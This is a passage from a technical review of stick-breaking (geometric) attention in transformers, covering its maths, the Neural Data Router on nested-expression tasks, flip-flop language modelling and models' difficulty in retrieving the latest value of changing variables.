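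Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024), in *On the Design Space Between Transformers and Recursive Neural Nets*, found the formula in their own Continuous Recursive Neural Network, another model for nested structures. In that model, the match probability is the probability that a position still exists. After computing an inner operation, the model softly deletes the positions it no longer needs, and the search for a left neighbour skips them. They describe this as one-directional geometric attention without queries and keys.

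### What follows from the product

Farther matches can't reduce a position's weight, because the formula for that weight doesn't include them. In the example, x=2 keeps its weight of 0.95 even if a thousand more assignments to x come before it, and all the earlier positions share at most 0.05. Under softmax, a thousand extra matches with the same score would reduce the weight of x=2 from 0.33 to 0.001. If two positions have the same match probability $p$, the farther one gets at most $(1-p)$ times the weight of the nearer one, which is 5% when $p = 0.95$.

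A better match further away has no such protection from a weaker one nearby. Suppose a position with a score of 1 is nearer than one with a score of 10. Softmax gives the better match 99.99% of the weight. Stick-breaking attention gives 73% to the nearer position, because a score of 1 already means a match probability of 0.73. It favours the nearest position that is good enough, so it is poorly suited to finding the highest-priority item in a set.

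A second property is that the weights may sum to less than one. Let $R_m$ be the weight left after the $m$ nearest positions, with $R_0 = 1$. The $m$-th position takes $R_{m-1} - R_m$. When we add these differences, everything cancels except the first and last terms, so for $n$ visible positions

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij} = 1 - R_n = 1 - \prod_{k}(1-p_{ik})$$

The input never assigns w, so every match probability for a query about w is 0.02, and the weights sum to only 0.096. The output is 0.34, compared with 3.6 under softmax. If one component of every value is fixed at 1, the head also outputs the total weight, which the next layer can use to distinguish a missing variable from one with a small value.

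Tan and colleagues cite earlier findings that softmax heads often put their weight on uninformative tokens when there is nothing to retrieve. They tried giving the leftover weight in stick-breaking attention to a learned vector in each head. This raised the average score of a 1.2-billion-parameter model on eight benchmarks only slightly, from 47.2 to 47.5.

The product also supplies information about order. If every position has a match probability close to 1, the head reads the position just before the query, which is what a first layer needs to bring a variable's name and number together. If every position has the same small probability $p$, the total weight at position $i$ is

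$$1-(1-p)^{i-1}$$

This total grows with $i$, so later layers can work out the position from it. With $p = 0.01$, it is 0.63 at position 101 and 0.99996 at position 1,001. After that it hardly changes, so a single head of this kind distinguishes positions only over a limited range.

With this information, a stick-breaking head can even average. Let the match probability at position $j$ be $1/j$, whatever the query. The weight of position $j$ is then

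$$\frac{1}{j} \prod_{k=j+1}^{i-1} \frac{k-1}{k} = \frac{1}{j} \cdot \frac{j}{i-1} = \frac{1}{i-1}$$

which is the same for every position. To average over matches only, the head would need $1/c$ at the $c$-th match and 0 elsewhere. The preference for the latest match is therefore a soft bias, though averaging takes carefully arranged scores here, while softmax can do it with all scores equal.

### Distance and what lies in between

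Taking the logarithm of the weight shows how this rule differs from a penalty on distance. Since $\log p = s - \log(1+e^s)$ and $\log(1-p) = -\log(1+e^s)$, the stick-breaking formula becomes

$$\log \alpha_{ij} = s_{ij} - \sum_{k=j}^{i-1} \log\!\left(1+e^{s_{ik}}\right)$$

Each position between the key and the query subtracts an amount that depends on its own score. In the example, a match subtracts 3.0 and a non-match subtracts 0.02. ALiBi, a widely used distance penalty, instead subtracts the same amount for every step.

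A fixed penalty must subtract 3 from the score per step to give one match 20 times the weight of an equally good match one step farther back. Matches score 2.94 and non-matches score −3.89, a difference of 6.8, so a non-match only three steps closer would outweigh a real match. The stick-breaking rule also gives a ratio of 20 to 1 between neighbouring matches, but three non-matches in between reduce the farther one's weight by only 6%.

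In the query about y, for example, three assignments to other variables are in front of y=7. Stick-breaking attention returns 6.42, while the distance penalty of 1 per step gave 5.22.

Opper, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) pursue the same aim within softmax in *TRA*, their paper on threshold relative attention. They identify two failures that make each other worse. Softmax can't fully remove irrelevant keys, and a learned position term may boost such keys at distances that never occurred in training. They therefore remove irrelevant keys from the softmax and measure distance only over the keys that remain. In the running example, x=5 would then be two steps from the query instead of three, and inserting more assignments to other variables wouldn't move it farther away. They report that the two changes together substantially improve length generalisation.

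### Leakage

Non-matches do take some weight, and over a long input these small amounts add up. If 1,000 non-matches with a match probability of 0.001 lie between the query and the match, the weight left when the search arrives is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

The other 63% has leaked to positions that don't match. More generally, $n$ non-matches with a small probability $\varepsilon$ leave about $e^{-\varepsilon n}$.

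Leakage resembles dispersion in softmax but depends on where the non-matches are. The table shows the weight of a single match with a probability of 0.95, among non-matches with a probability of 0.001 each. The softmax column uses the same scores.

| Non-matches | Softmax | Stick-breaking, match nearest to the query | Stick-breaking, match behind all non-matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
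| 1,000 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.65 | 0.95 | 0.00004 |

In stick-breaking attention, a recent match keeps its weight however long the input is, so there is no equivalent of the theorem that every softmax weight shrinks like $1/n$. A distant match gets much less weight than under softmax, because its weight falls exponentially with the number of positions between it and the query. Stick-breaking attention therefore works better for values that change often and were set recently than for a fact stated once at the start of a long document.

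Lower scores for non-matches reduce the leak. *Latest Exact Match Attention* proves a bound for the case in which matches score $\lambda$ and all other positions score $-\lambda$ or less. Each non-match then has a probability of at most $e^{-\lambda}$, and the match falls short of 1 by no more than that. Over $n$ positions, the latest match loses at most $n e^{-\lambda}$ of the weight, and because the weights sum to at most one, the other positions gain no more than this in total. Adding the two errors shows that the output differs from the latest match's value by at most

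$$2n\,e^{-\lambda}$$

times the length of the largest value vector.

$\lambda$ only has to grow with the logarithm of $n$ to keep this bound constant. At 4,000 positions, scores of about ±10.6 keep the error below 0.2 for values no larger than 1. The construction that makes softmax return the latest match needed scores of up to 36,000 for the same guarantee at that length. So stick-breaking attention can approximate rightmost-hard attention with scores of ordinary size if non-matches score low enough. Training doesn't always make them low enough. In the same paper's experiments, stick-breaking models trained on short lists failed on long ones, and setting their small match probabilities to zero largely fixed the problem.

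Leakage is worst before training. If all scores start near 0, every match probability is about 0.5, and the tenth position back gets only 0.1% of the weight. An untrained head therefore gives little weight to anything beyond the last few tokens. Raffel and colleagues had the same problem and solved it by adding a learned offset, initially negative, to all scores. If the offset were −4, the remaining weight would halve only every 38 positions.

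### Computing the product

Multiplying the factors directly causes numerical errors in the 16-bit formats that speed up training. In bfloat16, for instance, a match probability of 0.9997 rounds to 1. The factor $1-p$ is then 0, and every position farther away than that one gets no weight. A long product of factors below 1 can also become too small to represent.

Tan and colleagues therefore use the formula above to compute the logarithm of the weight. The formula replaces the product with a running sum from the query back towards the start, and they take the exponential at the end. For scores above 15, they use the score itself in place of $\log(1+e^s)$ because the two are almost equal and $e^s$ could overflow. Csordás and colleagues also use running sums for the two-sided version and subtract the terms that don't belong to a given position.

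Both methods still compare every query with every visible key, so the number of operations grows with the square of the length, as it does for softmax. The difference in speed comes from the software. Fast softmax implementations such as FlashAttention process the input in blocks and never store the full table of weights. Tan and colleagues adapted this approach, which keeps memory use proportional to the length, but the running sum requires processing the blocks in a fixed order. The forward pass moves from the query towards the start, while the backward pass, which computes the gradients, moves the other way. This ordering requires more coordination between parallel threads.

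On eight H100 graphics processors, a model with about a billion parameters trained on 21 billion tokens per day with stick-breaking attention, 29% fewer than the 29.5 billion with FlashAttention 2. Tan and colleagues expect that lower-level code could narrow the gap. But their stick-breaking models with one and three billion parameters did slightly better on average than softmax models with the same training.

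The rule also lets the program skip blocks of tokens, which softmax doesn't, because everything farther back gets zero weight once the weights sum to 1. Tan and colleagues implemented this only for the forward pass, where it made evaluation 9.3% faster on inputs of up to 16,000 tokens.

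## Composed and nested operations: the Neural Data Router

Csordás and colleagues designed geometric attention for the Neural Data Router, a model that evaluates expressions built from smaller expressions. To evaluate ((4*7)+2) modulo 10, a model has to multiply first, giving 8, and then add 2, giving 0. Csordás and colleagues suspect that ordinary transformers fail on deeper expressions because the architecture does nothing to favor carrying out the steps one at a time and in the right order. A transformer can instead merge several operations into one layer, which works on combinations it has seen but fails on longer ones.

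Nested expressions also produce competing matches. In "[SM [MIN 8 5] [MAX 3 4]]", SM adds its arguments modulo 10, so the answer is 5 + 4 = 9. Suppose a head has to find each digit's operator, and earlier layers have already computed each token's nesting depth. MIN, MAX and all four digits are nested two deep, so each digit's query matches both operators equally well and softmax would blend them. The right operator is always the closest match on the left. The directional term matters here too, because the 5 is equally far from MIN and MAX if each bracket and its operator form one token.

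### Shared layers, depth and the copy gate

The Neural Data Router combines geometric attention with three other features. The first is that all layers share the same weights, as in the earlier Universal Transformer. Any operation the model learns at one step is then available at every step.

The second is depth. The model needs at least as many layers as the longest chain of dependent operations. To choose the number of layers, Csordás and colleagues multiply the length of this chain by the number of layers each operation takes, then add a few to gather information at the start and read out the answer at the end. Because the layers share weights, a model can run more of them in testing than in training.

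The third is the copy gate, which lets a position wait. In ((4*7)+2), the plus sign and the 2 have to stay as they are while the model computes the product. Let $h$ be a position's vector before a layer, and let $a$ be the vector after the attention step. One feed-forward network uses $a$ to compute a proposed new vector $u$, and another uses it to compute a gate $g$:

$$g = \sigma(\text{FFN}_{\text{gate}}(a)), \qquad h_{\text{new}} = g \odot u + (1-g) \odot h$$

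Here $\sigma$ is the sigmoid and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors component by component. When $g$ is 0, the position skips the whole layer and keeps its old vector. An ordinary transformer adds each update to the old vector, so it can leave a vector unchanged only by producing an update of zero.

The gate depends on what attention retrieves, so the plus sign's gate can stay closed until both of its arguments are ready. In preliminary experiments, gates that ignored the attention output or couldn't skip a whole layer did no better than an ordinary transformer. The gates start almost closed. Their initial offset of −3 gives a value of about 0.05, so about half of each original vector remains after 14 untrained layers.

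### Three tasks

| Task | Example | Answer | Training problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compositional table lookup | 101 d a b | b(a(d(101))) | 1–5 functions | 9–10 functions |
| Nested arithmetic | ((4*7)+2) | 0 | Up to 5 deep | 7–8 deep |
| ListOps | [MED 4 8 5 [MAX 8 4 9]] | 6 | Up to 5 deep | 7–8 deep |

Table lookup uses eight symbols, such as 101, and nine functions, each a random one-to-one mapping from symbols to symbols. A model has to memorise the mappings and apply them in order. The symbol comes first in the forward version, as in "101 d a b", and last in the backward version, as in "b a d 101".

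ListOps consists of nested lists with four operators: minimum, maximum, median (rounded down) and sum modulo 10. Earlier versions allow shortcuts. For example, the answer to [MAX 9 [MIN …]] is 9 whatever the inner list contains. Csordás and colleagues therefore measured depth only along branches that affect the result, and balanced the test problems by this measure.

Arithmetic and ListOps inputs had at most 50 tokens. All the transformers were encoders, which see the whole input at once, and gave their answer at the last position. The researchers chose the gated models' settings using problems deeper than the training problems but shallower than the test problems. The models never trained on these problems, but their settings still reflect some information about performance beyond the training depths.

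### On table lookup, the gate matters most

The table shows the average accuracy over five runs on 9 or 10 functions. Guessing would get 0.125. All the transformers share weights across layers.

| Model | Forward | Backward |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, absolute positions | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| Softmax, relative positions | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| Softmax, relative positions, copy gate | 0.99 | 0.19 |
| Softmax, gated absolute/relative positions, copy gate | 0.98 | 0.98 |
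| Geometric attention | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Geometric attention, copy gate (Neural Data Router) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Bidirectional LSTM | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Geometric attention alone is barely better than guessing. Adding the gate to softmax attention with relative positions raises forward accuracy from 0.23 to 0.99, even though this combination has no built-in preference for the closest match.

The same model's accuracy of 0.19 on backward inputs seems to come from trouble finding the result at an unfamiliar distance, rather than from an inability to compose functions in reverse order. The model gives its answer at the last position. The final result appears right next to that position in the forward version, but near the start in the backward version, at a distance that changes with the number of functions. When Csordás and colleagues took the answer from the first position instead, accuracy fell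 to 0.17 on forward inputs and rose to 1.00 on backward ones. The model could therefore apply the functions in either order.

Gated absolute/relative positions solve this problem with a gate at each position that selects either distances or fixed places in the sequence. Geometric attention solves it without encoding distances, and Csordás and colleagues found geometric attention easier to train. So on this task, the advantage of geometric attention over softmax is in the final read, and a suitable positional encoding almost eliminates that advantage.

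The low scores of geometric attention without the gate may partly reflect the model's smaller size. It had 11 layers and vectors of 128 components, compared with 14 and 256 for the gated models, because the researchers couldn't get gateless models of comparable size to train well. The difference in depth can't be the whole explanation, since a Neural Data Router with only 10 layers scored 0.75 forward and 0.62 backward.

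They also replaced the copy gate with adaptive computation time, a mechanism that learns which layer to read each position's result from. This let them train 14 layers without the gate. After twice the usual number of training steps, geometric attention scored 0.97 forward and 0.45 backward, while softmax with relative positions scored 0.99 and 0.13. So the preference for the closest match helps somewhat without a copy gate, but only the combination of the two was reliable. Adaptive computation time controls when a position finishes, but these tasks require positions to wait before they start.

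### Arithmetic and ListOps give a cleaner comparison

A bidirectional LSTM can solve table lookup because it reads the input once in each direction, and one of these directions always matches the order of operations. In nested expressions, however, the first operation may be in the middle of the input.

| Model | Arithmetic | ListOps |
|---|---|---|
| Bidirectional LSTM | 0.82 | 0.57 |
| Softmax, absolute positions | 0.47 | 0.74 |
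| Softmax, relative positions | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Softmax, gated absolute/relative positions, copy gate | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Geometric attention, copy gate (Neural Data Router) | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The last two rows are the best evidence for the closest-match bias. Both models have the copy gate, the same number of layers and the same vector size. Csordás and colleagues tuned the settings for the softmax version and reused them for geometric attention, so the tuning didn't favour their own model. Geometric attention cut the error rate from 20% to 2% on arithmetic and from 10% to 1% on ListOps. On arithmetic, it reached 98% accuracy after 50,000 training steps, when the softmax version was at 73%.

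The comparison isn't perfect, because the softmax version's accuracy varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.16 on arithmetic and 0.06 on ListOps) and the two models rescaled the proposed vector $u$ differently. The researchers also report no results on these tasks for geometric attention without the gate, so only the table lookup results show the effect of removing it. The gain from 0.79 to 0.90 on ListOps is little evidence of the gate's effect, because the ungated model had 6 layers and the gated one had 20.

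### Too few layers

Csordás and colleagues also varied the number of layers in the Neural Data Router on table lookup:

| Layers | Training lengths (forward / backward) | 9–10 functions (forward / backward) |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 0.99 |
| 10 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.75 / 0.62 |
| 8 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.23 / 0.24 |
| 6 | 1.00 / 0.96 | 0.22 / 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.96 / 0.68 | 0.14 / 0.13 |

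The 8-layer and 14-layer models are indistinguishable at the training lengths. If each layer applies one function, eight layers can't apply ten functions, so part of the decline is unavoidable. The results fit the rule of one layer per function plus a couple extra, which predicts that ten functions need about 12 layers. With four layers, the model gets 96% of forward problems right at the training lengths, which include five functions in a row, so it must combine some functions in a single layer. This doesn't carry over to longer sequences.

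### What the attention maps show

On a backward table-lookup problem, each position except the last attends to its neighbour on the right. A position's gate stays closed until its neighbour's result is ready, so the gates open one after another. The last position attends to the leftmost function, which will hold the final answer.

ListOps needs a more complicated order. One of the examples that Csordás and colleagues inspected has five operators:

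| Operator | Arguments |
|---|---|
| MAX | 2, 4, 0, 8, 9 |
| MIN | 1, 7, 4 and the result of MAX |
| First MED | The result of MIN, and 7 |
| Second MED | 8, 5, 8 |
| SM (outermost) | The results of both MEDs, and 5, 0, 7 |

One head connects arguments to their operators. At first, only MAX and the second MED have all their arguments. Over the next two steps, other heads copy the results, 9 and 8, to the positions of these operators. The first head then connects the 9 to MIN. A few steps later, another head copies MIN's result, 1, to MIN's position, and two heads bring this 1 and the 7 to the first MED. Their median is 4, and the final sum is 24, or 4 modulo 10.

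Independent parts of the expression run in parallel, so the number of layers depends on the expression's depth rather than its number of operations. Each operation takes two layers here, one to connect the arguments and one to write the result.

These maps show the intended procedure, but they come from selected examples, and some heads had no clear role. Csordás and colleagues also found some of the same patterns in a softmax transformer with relative positions, so the maps don't prove that geometric attention caused these patterns.

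### Inputs several times longer

Testing on problems only two or three levels deeper than the training problems doesn't show how much deeper the model can go. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea trained the Neural Data Router on a million ListOps problems of up to 100 tokens, with at most six levels and five arguments per operator. They compared it with an ordinary transformer and with their own Continuous Recursive Neural Network. A recursive neural network repeatedly merges neighbouring parts of the input until a single vector remains, and this one learns the order of merging from data.

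| Test problems | Transformer | Neural Data Router, 24 layers | Neural Data Router, 48 layers | Continuous recursive network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8–10 levels, up to 100 tokens | 63% | 95% | 91% | 100% |
| 200–300 tokens, up to 20 levels | 19% | 33% | 29% | 99.9% |
| 900–1,000 tokens, up to 20 levels | 10% | 18% | 14% | 99.4% |
| 10 arguments, 100–1,000 tokens, up to 10 levels | 19% | 68% | 73% | 67% |
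| 15 arguments, 100–1,000 tokens, up to 10 levels | 16% | 56% | 61% | 46% |

The first row confirms the original result on slightly deeper problems. On much longer and deeper ones, the Neural Data Router's performance drops sharply. At two layers per operation, an expression with 20 levels needs 40 layers, so 24 are too few, but doubling them to 48 made the results worse. The shared layer therefore becomes unreliable when it runs more times than in training.

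Length alone doesn't explain the collapse either. The problems with 10 arguments could also be up to 1,000 tokens long, but they had at most 10 levels of nesting, and the model got about two-thirds of them right. On these problems it even beat the recursive network, which had been almost perfect on longer inputs with the usual number of arguments.

Ray Chowdhury and Caragea had a stake in the comparison, but they used the ListOps settings that Csordás and colleagues had published. They attribute part of the difference to the recursive network's soft deletion of finished positions. That network stops when only one position is left. The Neural Data Router keeps every position, so an operand from a finished calculation can still match a later query, and it has no rule for stopping early. But it can connect positions in ways that don't form a tree of neighbouring parts, which the recursive network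 can't do.

The same pattern appeared on logical inference, where a model has to predict how two formulas are related. After training on formulas with up to 6 operators, the Neural Data Router got 74% right on formulas with 12, compared with 52% for the transformer and 92% for the recursive network.

An independent test also found nesting harder for the model than long lists of operands. Petruzzellis, Testolin and Sperduti (2024), in *Benchmarking GPT-4 on Algorithmic Problems*, trained the Neural Data Router on formulas with at most two levels of nesting and three operands per operation. Accuracy exceeded 85% on all tasks at the training difficulty. Across test formulas with two to four levels and two to four operands, it averaged only 54% on ListOps, 38% on arithmetic and 24% on simplifying algebraic expressions. On arithmetic and algebra, the model handled a fourth operand better than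 a third level of nesting.

Their tasks were harder in other ways, with numbers between −100 and 100 and answers of more than one token, so the figures don't measure the effect of shallow training alone. But ordinary transformers have the same weakness. *Exploring Depth Generalization in Large Language Models for Solving Recursive Logic Tasks* (2025) reports that these models' accuracy on nested Boolean expressions (built from true, false, and, or, and not) depends much more on nesting depth than on the number of operators.

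### New combinations of familiar functions

A model can also fail even when test inputs are no longer than those in training. *CTL++* (Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2022) divides the table-lookup functions into two groups. In one version, successive functions always come from different groups in training but all come from the same group in testing. The other version reverses this.

On the new combinations, the Neural Data Router averaged 34% in the first version and 75% in the second. An ordinary transformer with shared layers averaged 21% and 75%, and a bidirectional LSTM averaged 95% and 100%. None of the Neural Data Router's 25 runs exceeded 95% in the first version, and only eight did in the second.

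The researchers examined a failed run of the second version and found that the model had learned two different vectors for the symbol 6, one for each group of functions that produced it. At test time, a function received a vector that it had never received in training. Attention can read the right position and still pass on a value that the next operation can't use. The preference for the closest match doesn't address this problem, because it affects only where a head reads.

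### The gate and the shared layer without geometric attention

Other models use some of the same components with softmax attention. Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2024), in *Investigating Recurrent Transformers with Dynamic Halt*, combined a similar gate with shared layers and a learned rule for when to stop. On ListOps problems mostly like those in training, this model got 83% right with the gate and 59% without it. On problems of 200 to 300 tokens, it got only 18% and 15% right, respectively.

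A model that reads the input in fixed chunks and carries a memory from one to the next did worse on familiar problems (58%) but better on longer ones (38%). Ray Chowdhury and Caragea suggest that softmax over a long input lets in too much noise, and that a limited field of view prevents this. Both results fit the idea that the gate helps a model learn the procedure but isn't enough for it to read the right positions on longer inputs. However, none of these models used geometric attention, and they had about a tenth as much training data as the Neural Data Router.

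Sharing layers has a limited effect by itself. *What Makes Recurrence Generalize Across Lengths?* (2026) compared one repeated layer with seven separate layers on sequences of swaps, using more repetitions for longer sequences. On 11 to 19 swaps, more than in training, the repeated layer got 90.6% of answers entirely right and the separate layers got 28.1%. The figures fell to 4.6% and 0% on 20 to 40 swaps, and the repeated layer had no advantage beyond 40.

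Chen (2026), in *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer*, found that a repeated block of layers came within two percentage points of ordinary transformers on nested Boolean logic, with less than a quarter of their parameters. The repeated block clearly outperformed them only on a graph task where the attention mask already encoded which nodes were connected.

### Deciding the order before attention starts

The recursive networks can generalise almost perfectly on ListOps without being given the expression's structure. *Beam Tree Recursive Cells* (2023) describes another such network, which generalises almost perfectly to longer and deeper problems. In *Efficient Beam Tree Recursion*, Ray Chowdhury and Caragea (2023) reduced its memory use by a factor of 10 to 16 and set a new record on the task. Problems with more arguments per operator remain difficult for these networks, even when researchers supply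 the correct structure.

In *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations*, Ito, Puri and colleagues (2026) went further and built the order of operations into a transformer. Their model counts opening and closing brackets to find the most deeply nested expressions. It then restricts attention to within each of these expressions, so matches elsewhere have no effect. A small feed-forward network looks up each result, and a hard gate copies everything outside the selected expressions unchanged. The same layer repeats until no brackets are left.

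For "((1 or 0) and (not 0))", the first pass evaluates both inner expressions to 1, and the second pass evaluates "1 and 1". The attention step adds up the tokens inside each bracket instead of selecting one. This works because the order of the arguments doesn't matter for these operators.

The model learns from examples which tokens open and close an expression and what each operator does. It was trained only on problems one or two levels deep, but it solved every test problem from 3 to 30 levels deep on Boolean logic, arithmetic and ListOps. The longest had more than 41,000 tokens. The ListOps version has 4,416 parameters. All ten training runs succeeded on arithmetic, and nine of ten succeeded on each of the other two tasks.

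Softmax transformers with a repeated layer and the same training failed as soon as the problems had three levels. On arithmetic, they got between 10% and 23% right, while guessing would get 10%. With the same training, the continuous recursive network scored 67% on ListOps with three levels and 17% with ten, though it was almost perfect after training on up to six levels. Even a model with a strong preference for the right kind of structure may therefore need examples with more than two levels.

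The exact results depend on explicit brackets. Ito and colleagues point out that their model counts brackets rather than discovering structure, and that it handles at most three arguments per operator. The model doesn't directly support long addition with carrying, where each digit depends on the result for the previous digit. The Neural Data Router doesn't require brackets, and the table-lookup problems it solved contain none.

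## Retrieving the latest value of something that changes

Looking up the latest value of something that keeps changing tests whether a model can find the closest match more directly than evaluating a nested expression does. Evaluating a nested expression takes several abilities at once, so we can't tell from a wrong answer whether a head read the wrong position.

### Remembering one bit

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing Attention Glitches with Flip-Flop Language Modeling*, reduced this kind of lookup to a single bit. A flip-flop string alternates between instructions and bits. The instruction w (write) stores the next bit in memory, i (ignore) leaves memory unchanged, and r (read) requires the next bit to equal the stored one. For example:

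w 0 i 1 w 1 i 0 r 1

The head has to find the latest write. If it averages the two written bits, it gets 0.5, which doesn't determine the answer. Reading the nearest bit also fails here, because that bit is an ignored 0.

This is the simplest of the reset machines that Yang, Chiang and Angluin chained together to recognise star-free languages. Rare errors matter in a chain, because a model that gets 99.9% of lookups right completes 1,000 in a row without an error only 37% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore count any accuracy below 100% as a failure.

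They trained models on strings of 512 symbols in which 80% of the instructions were "ignore" on average. They then tested the models on similar strings, on sparse strings with few writes, and on dense strings with many. Sparse and dense strings are possible but very rare in the training data.

| Test strings | Ignore instructions | Average writes per string | Reads tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the training strings | 80% | 26 | 26,508 |
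| Sparse | 98% | 3.5 | 353,875 |
| Dense | 10% | 115 | 345,781 |

A one-layer LSTM with 133,000 parameters needed only 500 training steps to make no errors on any of these strings, and it did so in all 100 training runs. The standard transformer in the study had six layers and 19 million parameters and trained for 10,000 steps. Apart from a few runs that hadn't converged, transformers made no errors on strings like those in training. They were mostly right on sparse strings but made scattered errors, and they made errors on dense strings too. The error rate varied widely between runs that differed only in their random seed, and even between checkpoints of the same run.

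Liu and colleagues then trained more than 10,000 transformers to find a remedy. Adding sparse and dense strings to the training data worked best by a wide margin. With those strings added, 6 of 25 runs made no errors on the three test sets. More training on the original kind of string reduced errors on sparse strings but increased them on dense ones. The number of layers, heads and vector components had no consistent effect.

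Penalties that pushed each head to concentrate its weights on fewer positions cut errors by about a factor of ten. Randomly blanking half the components in the token vectors cut errors on sparse strings by about a factor of 100. On dense strings, fixed positional encodings helped more than learned ones. None of these changes, alone or combined, reliably eliminated the errors without the added data.

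The penalties made attention sharp, but some heads focused on the wrong position. In one case, a one-layer model put its attention weight on an early write instead of the latest one. Liu and colleagues suspect that causal masking is the cause, because early writes are visible to more queries and so are the right answer more often during training.

### Two ways to miss the latest write

Liu and colleagues prove one result about soft attention and another about hard attention. The first is that dispersion keeps the largest attention weight from staying close to 1 as the string grows.

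They add that spreading attention over ignored bits need not cause errors. A head can give those bits a value of zero, and layer normalisation can then scale the remaining signal back up. Older writes are harder to remove because they match the query as well as the latest one does.

The head is guaranteed to be right only if the latest write gets more weight than all the older ones combined, as in Chiang and Cholak's weighted vote on FIRST. A lead of about 3.2 is enough for the 26 writes in an average training string, but the 115 writes in an average dense string require 4.7. A head that is just sharp enough for the training strings can therefore fail on dense ones.

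The second proof concerns one head in one layer that uses a simple positional encoding, a number proportional to the position. The score that a query at position $i$ gives to a key at position $j$ then has the form

$$s_{ij} = u + a\,j + c\,i + b\,ij$$

Here $u$ depends on both the query's symbol and the key's symbol, $a$ depends only on the query's, $c$ depends only on the key's, and $b$ is the same for all symbols. Liu and colleagues proved that the head can retrieve the right value at every length only if $b$ is zero. If $b$ is positive and the only write is at the start, the last position outscores that write once the string is long enough, although the last position contains nothing to retrieve. If $b$ is negative and there is a second write near the end, the older write outscores the newer one once the string is long enough.

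Even a tiny nonzero $b$ can make retrieval fail on long inputs. For a query at position $i$, the score rises with $j$ at a rate of $a + b\,i$. With $a = 0.01$ and $b = -0.00001$, the latest of several writes has the highest score for queries before position 1,000, and the oldest has the highest score after that. Training on 512 symbols doesn't reveal the error. Replacing softmax with hard attention doesn't help, because the wrong position has the highest score.

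Liu and colleagues saw something similar in a one-layer model trained on strings of 500 symbols. They gave it a string of 834 symbols with only two writes. Early in the string, the model's attention went to the latest write, but toward the end it drifted to recent symbols that contained no information about the stored bit.

Whether soft attention can solve the task in principle depends on the assumptions. The results of Li and Cotterell and of Jerad and colleagues imply that soft attention with fixed precision and no positional encodings cannot recognize the flip-flop language.

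Recurrent models don't have this limit. *The Expressive Capacity of State Space Models* (2024) proves that a two-layer state space model, which carries a fixed-size memory from one position to the next, can handle flip-flop strings of any length at finite precision.

For strings of 512 symbols, however, Liu and colleagues proved that a two-layer transformer with positional encodings can do the task. Its first layer marks the bit that follows each write, and its second layer finds the latest mark using a score that rises with position. Their trained transformers also came close to a perfect solution once the training data included rare strings. The impossibility result therefore can't explain the errors in this experiment, since a solution existed but training on ordinary strings didn't reliably produce it.

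### Variables that change between questions

Tan and colleagues compared softmax attention with stick-breaking attention, which gives each match priority over all earlier ones. Their task, called multi-query repeated associative recall, uses many variables. Each input begins by assigning a value to every variable. Each time a variable's name appears after that, the model has to output the variable's current value, and the input then assigns it a new one. The same variable can come up several times.

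They trained models with two layers, one head per layer and inputs of 768 tokens. Softmax attention with rotary encoding handled up to 128 variables, while stick-breaking attention handled 192, the largest number they tested.

Outdated values may not be the only cause of this difference. If questions and reassignments fill the rest of the input, 32 variables leave room for about 11 questions per variable, 128 for two, and 192 for one. The inputs with the most variables then have the fewest old values per variable, so the failures beyond 128 variables could also come from difficulty in telling so many names apart.

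An attention map shows more directly how a model can attend to an outdated value. Tan and colleagues trained smaller models on 16 variables and looked at an input in which E is first 3 and later becomes 2. When the models had to recall E for the third time, the one with softmax attention attended to the original 3, while the stick-breaking model attended to the 2. This is a single selected example, and Tan and colleagues suggest that rotary encoding may have been at a disadvantage in such a small model.

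### Hundreds of old values in one prompt

Psychologists call it proactive interference when old information makes newer information harder to recall. In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models for this with lists such as "visual art: Braque; tools: hook remover; visual art: Pollock". The lists randomly interleaved 46 categories, each with 3 to 400 values, and the models had to report the latest value in each category.

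Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of values, and most models reached or approached zero. When there were few values, the wrong answers were mostly values from just before the last one. With more values, they came from further back, and at the highest numbers the models increasingly gave values that weren't in the list. Instructions to forget the earlier values helped only a little.

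Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models the same lists and asked, in separate questions, for the first and last values in a category. Average accuracy on the last value fell from 94% with 3 values per category to 3% with 300. Accuracy on the first value was still 96% with 50 values and fell to 25% with 300. Because both questions used the same lists, length alone can't explain the gap.

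This gap varied widely between models. Chattaraj and Raj summarise accuracy over all list lengths in a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude 4.5 Opus scored 178 for first values and 170 for last values, while OpenAI's o1 scored 186 and 22.

Wang and Sun found that larger models are better at recalling the last value, while Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relationship between size and recall. Chattaraj and Raj relied on estimated sizes for many proprietary models and included more models that use only part of their parameters for each token, both of which could hide an effect of size.

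In *When Context Changes*, Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B, an open-weight model, for the current value of a single variable, which makes errors easier to interpret. The model was almost perfect when the variable never changed. With two old values, its accuracy was 91% on 20-line inputs and 70% on 80-line inputs. With eight old values, it was 51% and 38%. Of the model's 333 errors, 331 were old values of the right variable.

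In a harder test, the variable had 256 old values, and a late message mentioned one of them again as obsolete. The table shows the number of answers of each kind out of 36:

| Model | Current value | Old value | Correct when the variable never changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 32 | 36 |
| GPT-4o | 4 | 32 | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 34 | 2 | 35 |
| GPT-5 | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36 | 0 | 36 |

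Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4o, in the top two rows, could write one sentence of reasoning before they answered, while the other three models could reason for thousands of tokens. That much reasoning lets a model compare several candidates in writing instead of finding the latest one in a single step. The large difference between the top two rows and the others therefore doesn't show that newer models have better attention.

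GPT-5 did worse in the study by Chattaraj and Raj, scoring 99 for last values. All 46 categories in that study kept changing, so the model had many more assignments to keep apart.

### Why an old value wins

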